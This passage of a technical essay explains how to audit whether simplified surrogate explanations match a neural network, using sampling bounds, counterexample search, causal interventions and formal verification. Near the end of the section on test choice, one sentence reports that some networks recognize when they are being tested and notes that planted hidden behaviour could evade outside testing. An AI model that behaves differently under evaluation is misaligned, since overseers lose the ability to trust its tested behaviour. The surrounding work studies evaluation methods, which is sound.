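Suppose the surrogate and the network disagree on a fraction ε of the inputs from the tested distribution D. One random input then gives a match with probability 1 − ε, and n independent inputs all match with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the auditor wants this probability to be no more than δ, she needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so n is about 3,000. After 3,000 matches in a row, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs from D. Her 10,000 matches lower the limit to 0.03%.

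The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, since neither appears in the formula. But it grows as the limit shrinks, so ruling out a disagreement rate of one in a million takes 3 million matches. Even with a limit of 0.03%, if the bank handles a million applications a year, the rule and the network could still differ on 300 of them.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

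The limit under D also gives a limit for a new source of inputs if no input is more than B times as likely under the new source as under D. The total probability of the inputs on which the surrogate and network disagree then grows by at most a factor of B. With B = 50, a limit of 0.1% becomes 5%. To keep the limit at 0.1% on the new source, the auditor would need 150,000 matches from D instead of 3,000.

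This is the worst case, in which all the disagreements fall on inputs that become 50 times as likely, and the auditor cannot rule it out without testing those inputs. If the new source can also produce inputs that had zero probability under D, no value of B is large enough, and the disagreement rate on those inputs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whatever the test results were.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give bounds that add a term for the change of source instead of multiplying by B. They wanted to know how a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as one group's email, would do on another. For a surrogate, the network takes the place of the correct labels. Their first bound then rests on a simple observation. The inputs on which surrogate and network disagree form a fixed set, so the rate of disagreement changes only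 as much as the probability of that set. Therefore

disagreement on the new source ≤ disagreement on D + the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs.

(Their theorem counts the last term twice, which is safe but looser than necessary.) Nobody can estimate that term reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also too pessimistic, because it covers every possible set, and a given surrogate and network could never disagree on most of them.

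Their second bound uses only sets of inputs on which two classifiers from a given class could disagree. If the surrogate and the network both belong to the class, their rate of disagreement can change between old and new inputs by at most the largest change in the probability of any such set. An auditor can estimate this largest change without running the network, by training a classifier of a suitable form to tell old inputs from new ones. If even the best such classifier does little better than guessing, the change is small. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes. A poor one makes the old and new inputs look more alike than they are, so the auditor's limit may be too low.

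Surrogates are usually simpler than the network, so the network is rarely in the same class. The bound then needs a third term, the smallest total error that any member of the class can achieve on the two sources together. Suppose the network multiplies two inputs, the additive surrogate is x1 + x2 − 1, and only the sign of the output counts. The old source produces the three tested inputs equally often, and the new source produces only (−1, −1). The surrogate makes no errors on the old source, the second term is 1, and the third is ⅓, because any additive rule gets at least one of the four inputs wrong. The total is 133%, so the bound rules out no error rate, and the surrogate is in fact wrong every time on the new source. But the auditor can calculate the third term only if she knows the network's outputs on the new source, which she was trying to predict.

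A later method replaces part of this bound with a search. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) looks for a "critic", a simple classifier that agrees with the model on the old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new. If no critic can disagree much, the model probably has a low error on the new data, provided that the correct labels don't differ from the model's predictions more than the worst critic does. As the paper states, any bound under a change of source requires some assumption. This one is plausible when a simple function of features that a trained model already computes would label the new data well. It is harder to accept for a surrogate, because the network's outputs take the place of the correct labels, and people build surrogates for networks that are not simple.

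The bound also depends on how well the search works. If the search misses the worst critic, the bound is too low, and the error can't be detected from the result. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that the existing training objectives for such critics are inconsistent, meaning that optimizing them may not produce the largest disagreement even with unlimited data. It proposes a consistent one.

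### The choice of angle in Bell's sign model

The choice of test can matter more than the number of tests, as Bell's sign model shows. The model agrees exactly with quantum theory when the angle between the detectors is 0, 90 or 180 degrees, so no amount of data at those angles can separate the two. At 45 degrees, the sign model predicts that both particles will give the same result in 25% of pairs, while quantum theory predicts 14.6%. An experimenter who measures 156 pairs can expect about 39 matches if the sign model is true and 23 if quantum theory is true. If she chooses the sign model whenever more than 30 pairs match, she will be wrong about 5% of the time whichever theory is true.

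The same calculation for other angles gives these approximate numbers of pairs, again with a 5% chance of error each way:

| Angle between settings | Same result, sign model | Same result, quantum theory | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |
| 1° | 0.56% | 0.008% | 540 |
| 20° | 11.1% | 3.0% | 100 |
| 45° | 25.0% | 14.6% | 156 |
| 60° | 33.3% | 25.0% | 320 |
| 80° | 44.4% | 41.3% | 2,700 |
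| 89° | 49.4% | 49.1% | 270,000 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The best angle is near 20 degrees. The gap there is smaller than its maximum at 39.5 degrees, but matching results are rarer in both theories, so their number varies less by chance.

If a network always gives the same output for the same input, one run on an input where the surrogate differs from it is enough to show the divergence. Bell could calculate in advance which measurement settings to test, but the auditor cannot calculate which input to try, so she has to sample or search unless her surrogate class has a test like the one for additive functions.

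Even an exact match on one input is very weak evidence that a surrogate matches the network on other inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with circuits of different sizes. A circuit with ten connections may compute a very different function from the network but happen to match its output on the sampled prompt. Adding connections can bring the circuit closer to the network overall while making the match on that prompt worse. A researcher who compared the two circuits on this prompt alone would choose the smaller one, even though it is further from the network overall.

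### The worst of a million pairs

An average score over many inputs avoids that problem but can still hide large failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked instead for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. Two are in GPT-2. One is the circuit for the task about who receives something, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third is in a small four-layer model and predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation should describe next.

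To run a circuit on its own, they replaced every signal from outside it with the signal the network produces on another prompt of the same kind. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which is 0 if the two sets are identical. If the network gave one name a probability of 1 and the circuit gave it a probability of q, the KL divergence would be ln(1/q), so a value of 5 would mean that q was about 1 in 150.

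They also worked out how many samples are needed to say something reliable about the worst cases. Let x be the true 99th percentile, the value that 99% of KL divergences stay below. The 99th percentile of a sample is too low about half the time, so they report a value slightly further up the sorted list. If that value is number k out of n, it is at least x whenever fewer than k of the samples fall below x. Each sample does so with probability p = 0.99, so

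Pr(reported value ≥ x) = Pr(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y is binomial with n trials and probability p.

They choose k by adding a safety margin to p, multiplying by n and rounding up. With a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 samples give 95% confidence for the 99th percentile. For the 99.9th percentile, 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 points require 31,236 samples. Reporting the largest value in the sample means setting k equal to n, which gives a probability of 1 − pⁿ. For p = 99.9% and 95% confidence, this requires about 3,000 samples, the same as for a run of matches. The formula covers any percentile below 100, but no sample can bound the maximum over all possible inputs.

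For each circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts to make a million pairs. Each prompt appears in 1,000 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and they suggest treating them as 1,000 samples. This gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with the half-point margin. The original tests of these circuits were less demanding. In the task about giving, for example, the replacement prompt always had the same place and object. The last two columns show results with pairs matched in the original way.

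| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives something | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

The choice of replacement prompts changes the mean for the first circuit by a factor of almost nine. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free mixing by arguing that, according to the published account, the circuit does not use the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. Free mixing is not the only cause of the failures, since in the matched results the maximum for the first circuit is still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

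In the ten worst pairs for that circuit, GPT-2 always named the right person, while the circuit's first choice was "them" in eight. Six of the ten prompts were about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Romance cannot be the whole explanation, because the other four prompts, including the worst, were about a basketball. But some dependence on the object fits Zhang and colleagues' later work on the parts missing from a circuit for this task.

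The worst cases for the other two circuits were easier to explain:

- Function parameters: seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit usually answered "file" although the word did not occur in the prompt it was completing, so signals from outside the circuit must matter for this task.
- Later year: the worst pairs combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few possible endings, with a replacement prompt ending in 01, which leaves almost all of them. Even there, the circuit's first choice was the same as the network's.

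The mean of 2.09 therefore makes the later-year circuit look worse than it is. For all three circuits, the ten worst inputs were more informative than the average, because they suggested what was missing.

### Searching for counterexamples

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found their worst cases by sorting a large random sample, which works only if the sample contains some. A directed search uses each failure, or the network's internal values, to decide what to try next.

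An early example is *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). A recurrent network reads a string one character at a time and updates a vector of internal values after each. The surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine that also reads one character at a time but has only a limited number of states, some of which mean "accept". The method repeats four steps:

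1. A learning algorithm asks the network about selected strings and proposes an automaton that fits the answers.
2. The search sorts the network's internal vectors into a few groups, which serve as the states of a second, rough automaton.
3. It explores both automata in parallel until they conflict, then runs the network on strings that could settle the conflict.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton, the string is a counterexample and the learning algorithm revises its proposal. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and the search splits a group.

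One test used networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses in strings that could also contain the letters a to z. The directed search and a version that looked for counterexamples by drawing random strings each had 400 seconds. For one network, the directed search found ten counterexamples and random sampling found two. Most of the ten were nested one level deeper than the one before, so the automaton learned one more level each time. The final automaton from the directed search agreed with the network on 99.98% of the network's training strings, compared with 87.12% for the one from random sampling.

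Random strings are unlikely to reveal the divergence here because they rarely contain deep nesting. With 28 possible characters, a random string of length six has a 1 in 482 million chance of being "((()))". An automaton that handles only two levels of nesting would therefore pass almost any test that uses such strings.

The search also exposed mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. A surrogate for this network would need to reproduce such mistakes, but an auditor could not have discovered them from a test set on which the network was always right.

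If the search finds no more conflicts, it accepts the automaton, but this does not prove that the automaton and the network agree. The groups may still be too coarse to reveal a difference, and the paper reports that the method can accept small, incorrect automata unless it starts with some precautions. For networks with complicated behaviour, the automata grow quickly and the search runs out of time.

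Recent searches use language models to write the test cases. The pipeline in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs a language model on many prompts, picks out unexpected responses and investigates each by editing the prompt. Suppose a model makes a coding error and the proposed explanation is that misleading parameter names caused it. Renaming the parameters should then remove the error, and the pipeline can test this. An explanation used this way is a small surrogate because it predicts the model's output on a family of related prompts. The paper limits its claims to behaviour and does not treat a correct prediction as evidence about the model's internal computation.

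*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies a similar search to single features. A language model reads examples that activate a feature and proposes what the feature detects, such as a pattern found in reasoning. It then writes two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should still activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that should fail to activate it. Both are run through the target model to measure whether the feature activates, so the test doesn't rely on the judgment of the model that wrote them.

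Counterexamples from a search do not show how common disagreements are. If a search finds ten, they may be the only ten, or the surrogate may disagree with the network on a tenth of all inputs. To estimate the rate, the auditor needs random inputs from the source she cares about. There is also no equivalent of the 3,000-match rule for a search that finds no disagreements, because the strength of that evidence depends on how well the search finds disagreements that exist. The auditor can measure this by running the search on surrogates with known faults.

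### Auditing explanations one decision at a time

Sampling and search both require the auditor to be able to compare the surrogate and the network on inputs that matter. People outside a company often have much less access. Suppose the bank sends every applicant a letter with a decision and an explanation that is supposed to hold for similar applicants, and the applicants pool their letters to check whether the explanations are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can require an enormous number of letters.

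In their framework, an explanation for an input x consists of a region around x and a simple rule that should match the network inside it. The local loss is the share of the data in that region on which the rule and the network differ. The auditor sets the highest local loss she will accept, γ, and wants to estimate what share of explanations exceed it. She receives n random inputs, along with the network's decision and the explanation for each. She cannot choose the inputs or run the network herself.

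The critical quantity is what they call locality, the share of the data that falls in the smallest region. Call it r, and let t be the larger of two error tolerances, one for the auditor's estimate and one for the threshold. The theorem has these conditions:

- Both tolerances are below 1/48, and γ is below ⅓.
- r is smaller than the square of the tolerance for the estimate.
- The data are not concentrated on single points. At every point, at least one feature must have a value that occurs with probability zero, as an exact weight in kilograms would.

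Then for every auditing method there is a classifier, with explanations of locality r, for which the method gives an inaccurate estimate with probability at least ⅓ whenever

n ≤ c₀ / (t · r^(1 − c₁t)),

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When t is small, the number of letters must therefore grow almost in proportion to 1/r. The explanations in the proof are as simple as they could be. Each region is a box, and the rule gives the same decision everywhere in it.

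An explanation can be checked only against other inputs in its region. If a region holds a billionth of the data, an input from it will almost certainly be the only one from that region in a sample of a million. The harder part of the proof shows that combining weak evidence from many regions does not help. For this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct classifiers for which a few points in each region give no information about the local loss.

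They also describe an auditing method that works when the regions are large enough. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs 1/a² + 1/(r γ² b²) letters, where a is the tolerance for the estimate and b the tolerance for the threshold. The number of letters also grows as 1/r, so the size of the regions decides whether an audit is practical.

The region where an explanation holds can be tiny even for simple data. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the network gives the middle one a different label from the other two. Suppose a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is meant to hold within some ball. Either it is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions that fraction is less than one in a billion. A larger ball includes too much of the curved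 surface for a straight boundary to fit.

The lower bound is a worst case, so some sets of explanations may be easier to check. Some popular methods, including SHAP, do not fit the framework. The bound also applies only to people who cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who could run the network on inputs from a chosen region would need about 3,000 of them to bound the local loss at 0.1%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore argue for a third party with more access to the model. An auditor with that access would still need realistic inputs from the region, and may have to make them up if the region contains only a billionth of the data.

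### How the choice of tests hides a divergence

Testing a surrogate on the data used to build it is the simplest way to miss a divergence. Suppose the auditor had considered a million rules, each of which disagreed with the network on 0.1% of applications. On average, about 50,000 of them would match the network on all of 3,000 random applications by luck. If she picked one of those, the 3,000 matches would be almost no evidence of how well it matched the network on other applications. To allow for k candidate rules, she has to replace ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(k/δ), which raises the number of matches she needs from 3,000 to about 16,800 for a million rules. She needs only 3,000 if she fixes the rule first and then tests it on fresh applications.

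Local explanations can overfit in the same way. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that fit their explanations to one shared sample of m inputs. The paper bounds the average error on new inputs by the error on the sample plus a penalty. The penalty is the complexity of the explanations multiplied by a factor that depends on how much their neighbourhoods overlap. This factor is 1 if the neighbourhoods are all the same and √m if none overlap. Complexity typically shrinks as 1/√m, so with no overlap, more data does not reduce the penalty. As with Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's regions, narrower explanations are harder to trust, but wider neighbourhoods, which lower the penalty, are harder for a simple function to fit.

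A tester can also remove the disagreements by keeping only the inputs that the network gets right. For example, the best-known circuit for the task about giving reproduces few of GPT-2's errors. If the tester excluded the prompts that cause those errors, no number of tests could reveal this failure. Discarding undetected pairs in Pearle's model has a similar effect. Scoring the surrogate against the correct answer causes a related problem, because a surrogate that is right where the network is wrong then counts as a success.

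Researchers also use fidelity scores to choose between surrogates, and the score can lead them to the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of same-sized circuits found in language models by four automatic methods. Geng and colleagues scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then counted how often it gave the network's answer on 100 others. For most tasks, matching the network's wrong answers also counted as agreement. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score gave the network's answer less often.

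Some of these reversals are expected. KL divergence measures differences in probability, and a small difference can change the answer when the leading answers are nearly tied, while a larger one elsewhere may not. With only 100 prompts, chance can also reverse the order of two similar circuits. But neither explanation accounts for the largest effects. In pairs made by altering the known later-year circuit, the worse circuit received the better score in 4.4% of cases when signals from another prompt replaced those outside the circuit, and in 53.4% when zeros replaced them. In the reversed cases with zeros, the circuit with the better score had lower agreement by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

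Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to "context distortion". Removing the rest of the network changes the inputs that the circuit's parts receive, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement signals. Restoring some of the network's original signals corrected the order in 96 of the 100 persistent reversals they selected. Their measure of agreement also replaces signals from outside the circuit, so it is not perfectly neutral, but they used the same measure for every circuit they compared.

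Artificial inputs raise a similar problem for surrogates fitted around one case. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether the altered texts that LIME generates could have come from the same distribution as real texts close to the original. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared 20 altered texts with the 20 nearest real ones, and a statistical test detected a difference between the groups every time. The classifier's outputs on the two groups also differed detectably in 72% of cases, and in all cases when each group had 200 texts. Such tests can detect differences too small to matter, especially with larger samples, but in some cases the surrogate's fidelity also fell as the difference grew.

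Some artificial inputs could not exist. Burger added random noise to census records with five numerical features, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so noise makes each of these two values negative about half the time, and only a quarter of such records keep both at zero or above. Making the noise follow the correlations between features did not help, because most records still started at zero, the lowest possible value, for gains and losses. Burger also found that changing the sampling method changed the surrogate's coefficients without a comparable change in its disagreement with the model, so someone checking only the fidelity score would not have noticed that the explanation had changed.

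A surrogate can match a network on impossible records and fail on real ones, because training never constrained the network's outputs on impossible records. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a real input and measuring how well explanations fitted at nearby points predict the network's output there. Tests on realistic inputs can still miss a divergence. Some networks recognize tests, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, and in theory a network can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test from outside can find.

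## Ruling out a divergence by intervention and proof

An auditor with access to the network's internals can go beyond comparing outputs in two ways. She can overwrite internal values during a run to test whether the surrogate's steps have counterparts in the network. She can also use the weights to limit how much the output could change on untested inputs, and so prove that a whole region of inputs contains no large divergence.

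### Copying one value from another run

Lange and colleagues tested transcoders on the hand-built network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is small enough to show how an intervention works. Suppose the surrogate is a rule with two intermediate values, P and Q. P is true if a and b differ, Q is true if c and d differ, and the output is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. In the network's first layer, the sum of units e and f represents P, and the sum of g and h represents Q.

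An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, copies a value from one run into another:

1. Run the surrogate and the network on a base input, a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1. P is true and Q is false, so both output 0.
2. Run them on a second input, a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, d = −1. P is false and Q is true, so both output 0 again.
3. Run the surrogate on the base input once more, but with Q copied from the second run. P and Q are now both true, and the output is 1.
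4. Run the network on the base input with g and h copied from the second run. The four units are then e = 1, f = 0, g = 1 and h = 0, and the last unit computes ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1.

Both outputs change from 0 to 1, although neither input produces a 1 by itself. The 16 inputs give 256 pairs of a base and a second input, and the surrogate and the network agree on all of them.

The lookup table that the cross-layer transcoder learned fails this test because copying g and h does not affect its answer. It disagrees with the network in the 64 of 256 cases where a and b differ in the base input and the copying changes Q. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions whose outcome the surrogate predicts correctly, and the two-step rule scores 100%.

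### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) states the definition using a map from the network's internal states to those of the simpler algorithm, which must cover every state of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every permitted intervention on the algorithm corresponds, under this map, to an intervention on the network with the same effect.

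In the strict version, each variable has its own neurons, as P has e and f. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. A looser version therefore transforms a layer's values with a reversible function, called an alignment map, swaps some of the transformed values, and then transforms everything back. Distributed alignment search, a popular way to find such a map, trains it until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. The map is usually linear, so each variable corresponds to one or a few directions in the layer's space of values.

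Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes swaps that should *not* matter if the explanation is correct. Under the two-step rule, all that matters about c and d is whether they differ. A tester can therefore replace g = 1 and h = 0 with g = 0 and h = 1, taken from an input in which c and d differ the other way round. Parts of the network that the explanation leaves out can take their values from a random input. If the network does its task as well as before, the explanation passes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that resampling from other inputs keeps the internal values close to those in normal use.

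A pass means little if the explanation allows few swaps. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters allows none, so it can never fail. The result is also an average over the tested inputs, so rare failures have little effect on it.

### When a successful swap misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can have the predicted effect even when the network does not normally use the swapped values. Its example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, whose values are x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

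Now a tester takes the direction halfway between the first and second units and copies the network's position along it from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit only supplied a difference between the two runs, and through that difference the swap activated the second unit, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant. The tester would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

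Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, in the task about who receives something. The circuit for this task depends on a signal about which of the two names came first. The researchers searched for a direction that carries this signal in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to play no significant part, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name each swap removed, where 100% leaves no preference on average and more than 100% reverses it.

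| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

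Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping only one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. Such parts can lie in at least 2,304 dimensions, because a matrix reduces the layer's 3,072 internal values to 768.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". They agree the effect is probably common but regard it as a fact about the geometry of networks. They also argue that the diagnosis would rule out good explanations. For example, the third unit in the three-unit network plainly carries the input, and copying it from the run on 5 gives an output of 5. They calculate that the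 output is only 1.8 if the part of that direction that cannot affect the output is removed first.

That figure depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled to length 1, which Wu and colleagues did not do. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the third unit keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading direction keeps 40%. Either way, the diagnosis does not single out the misleading direction in this network, so the objection still holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer puts the misleading direction in the third unit's place. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix values from different components.

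The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues point out that the swap in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% in their own study of another model, which they take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that half of the preference is a lot for one component, since three like it would change the answer.

A simple precaution is to swap the whole component as well as the direction. If the direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, the network does not normally produce that effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this comparison and finds a milder version of the problem in the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. Swapping that direction removed 140.7% of the preference, while swapping the entire residual stream removed 123.6%. Training a direction to have the largest possible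 effect can therefore exaggerate even a real effect.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

Both sides of that dispute worked with directions, which are linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, almost any algorithm passes as an abstraction of almost any network. Their theorem covers interventions that use values produced by real inputs, and it has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
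- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has values that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. If a layer still contains everything about the input, a complicated enough alignment map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and set internal values that make the network give that output. We would then credit the network with a computation that the map performs. Similarly, hidden variables can reproduce any correlation if they may depend freely on the measurement settings.

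The theorem shows that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that training would find the map or that the map would work on new inputs, but their experiments suggest that both often happen. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task about giving, and scored the maps on inputs not used in training. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

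In another task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that the inputs were equal in both pairs or in neither. In practice, one of the three proposed algorithms scored near 50% under every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps were too small. But a high score is evidence about the network only if the map is too simple to have produced the score by itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple the map must be. A sensible check is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights.

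### From tested points to a whole region

Interventions still test one pair of inputs at a time. To cover inputs that nobody has run, the auditor needs a limit on how quickly the gap between surrogate and network can change. Let d(x) = s(x) − f(x), and suppose that between any two inputs in a region, d changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose also that every input x in the region has a tested input y within a distance r, and that surrogate and network agree to within η at every tested input. Then

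|d(x)| ≤ |d(y)| + |d(x) − d(y)| ≤ η + Lr.

Agreement at the tested points therefore guarantees agreement to within η + Lr everywhere in the region. L has to come from the weights, because test runs, however many, cannot rule out a jump in the network's output between two tested inputs. A safe value for L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference, plus the surrogate's own limit, but this value is often far too high.

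Bell's sign model for the pair agrees exactly with quantum theory at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, so η is 0. The gap between the two correlations changes by at most 2/π per radian, and no angle is more than 45 degrees, or π/4 radians, from one of these three. The matches therefore guarantee agreement to within 2/π × π/4 = 0.5, though the largest actual gap is 0.21. To guarantee agreement to within 0.01, an experimenter would need exact matches at about 100 angles, 1.8 degrees apart.

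The number of test points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the loan network and its surrogate give probabilities of approval, every input runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applications is the largest difference in any single input. If L = 2 and the two agree to within 0.01 at the tested points, then r can be at most 0.02 to guarantee agreement to within 0.05. The points can then be 0.04 apart, so each input needs 25 values.

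| Number of inputs | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 625 |
| 5 | 9.8 million |
| 10 | 95 trillion |
| 20 | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 784 (a small greyscale image) | about 10¹⁰⁹⁶ |

Rearranging the points would not reduce the number needed, because each point covers a cube with sides of 0.04, and with n inputs it takes 25ⁿ such cubes to fill the region. The auditor's random matches avoided this growth, but rare disagreements of any size remained possible.

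### Circuits with a proof

Verification programs avoid the grid by calculating with whole regions at once. They start with a range for every input and compute a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular unit is active, and repeat the calculation for each.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this method to find circuits. They call a circuit C input-robust on a region Z if, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values,

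‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the full network's and δ is the tolerance. This is a claim of matching outputs on a wider stated domain, with a small error allowed.

Verification programs normally check one network, so Hadad and colleagues combined a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network with shared inputs and two sets of outputs. The program then has to show that no input in Z makes the two sets differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, they started with the full network and went through its parts from the last layer to the first, deleting each part if the remaining circuit still passed this check.

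They compared this with a version that deletes a part if the outputs stay close on three sample images. For the proofs, Z contained every image whose pixels all stay within a small amount, such as 0.01, of the matching pixels in one of those three. They used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and gave it 45 seconds for each question.

| Task | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that proved robust | Size of proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
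|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 of 72 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 of 72 filters | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 of 48 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 of 48 filters | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 of 8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 of 8 filters | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a third of a second each. All the proved circuits are robust by construction, so the interesting result is that they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the check of the sampled circuit timed out.

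A circuit fails the check if it has even one bad image anywhere in the region, so the low pass rates for sampled circuits don't mean that these circuits usually fail. The sampled version tested only three images. The rates also depend on the criterion. For the three classification tasks, Hadad and colleagues compared only the score for the correct class, so a proved circuit could still choose a different class from the network. When they required the correct class's score to stay clearly above the next-highest score, 73% of the sampled digit circuits passed. The proved circuits then had 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

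A proof over a larger region is more useful, but the circuit is harder to read. When each pixel in the digit images could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, no sampled circuit was robust, and the proved circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. Even that region contains only slightly altered copies of three images, and a new handwritten digit would almost certainly lie outside it. These proofs therefore complement random testing but cannot replace it.

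Holding the rest of the network at zero is also an arbitrary choice. Hadad and colleagues therefore certified a second property, which lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that inputs near the samples would produce. Circuits found using zeros or average values had this property in 33% to 63% of cases. For the object classifier, 31% of these checks timed out.

All four networks are small. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and the largest set of parts searched was the object classifier's 72 filters. Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that it remains out of reach for state-of-the-art models, so this method cannot yet certify a circuit in a large language model.

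### Compact proofs

An explanation of a network can shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The surrogate is "return the largest number", so a network's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs is also its rate of agreement with the surrogate. Running every input gives the exact rate, but Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on it with much less calculation.

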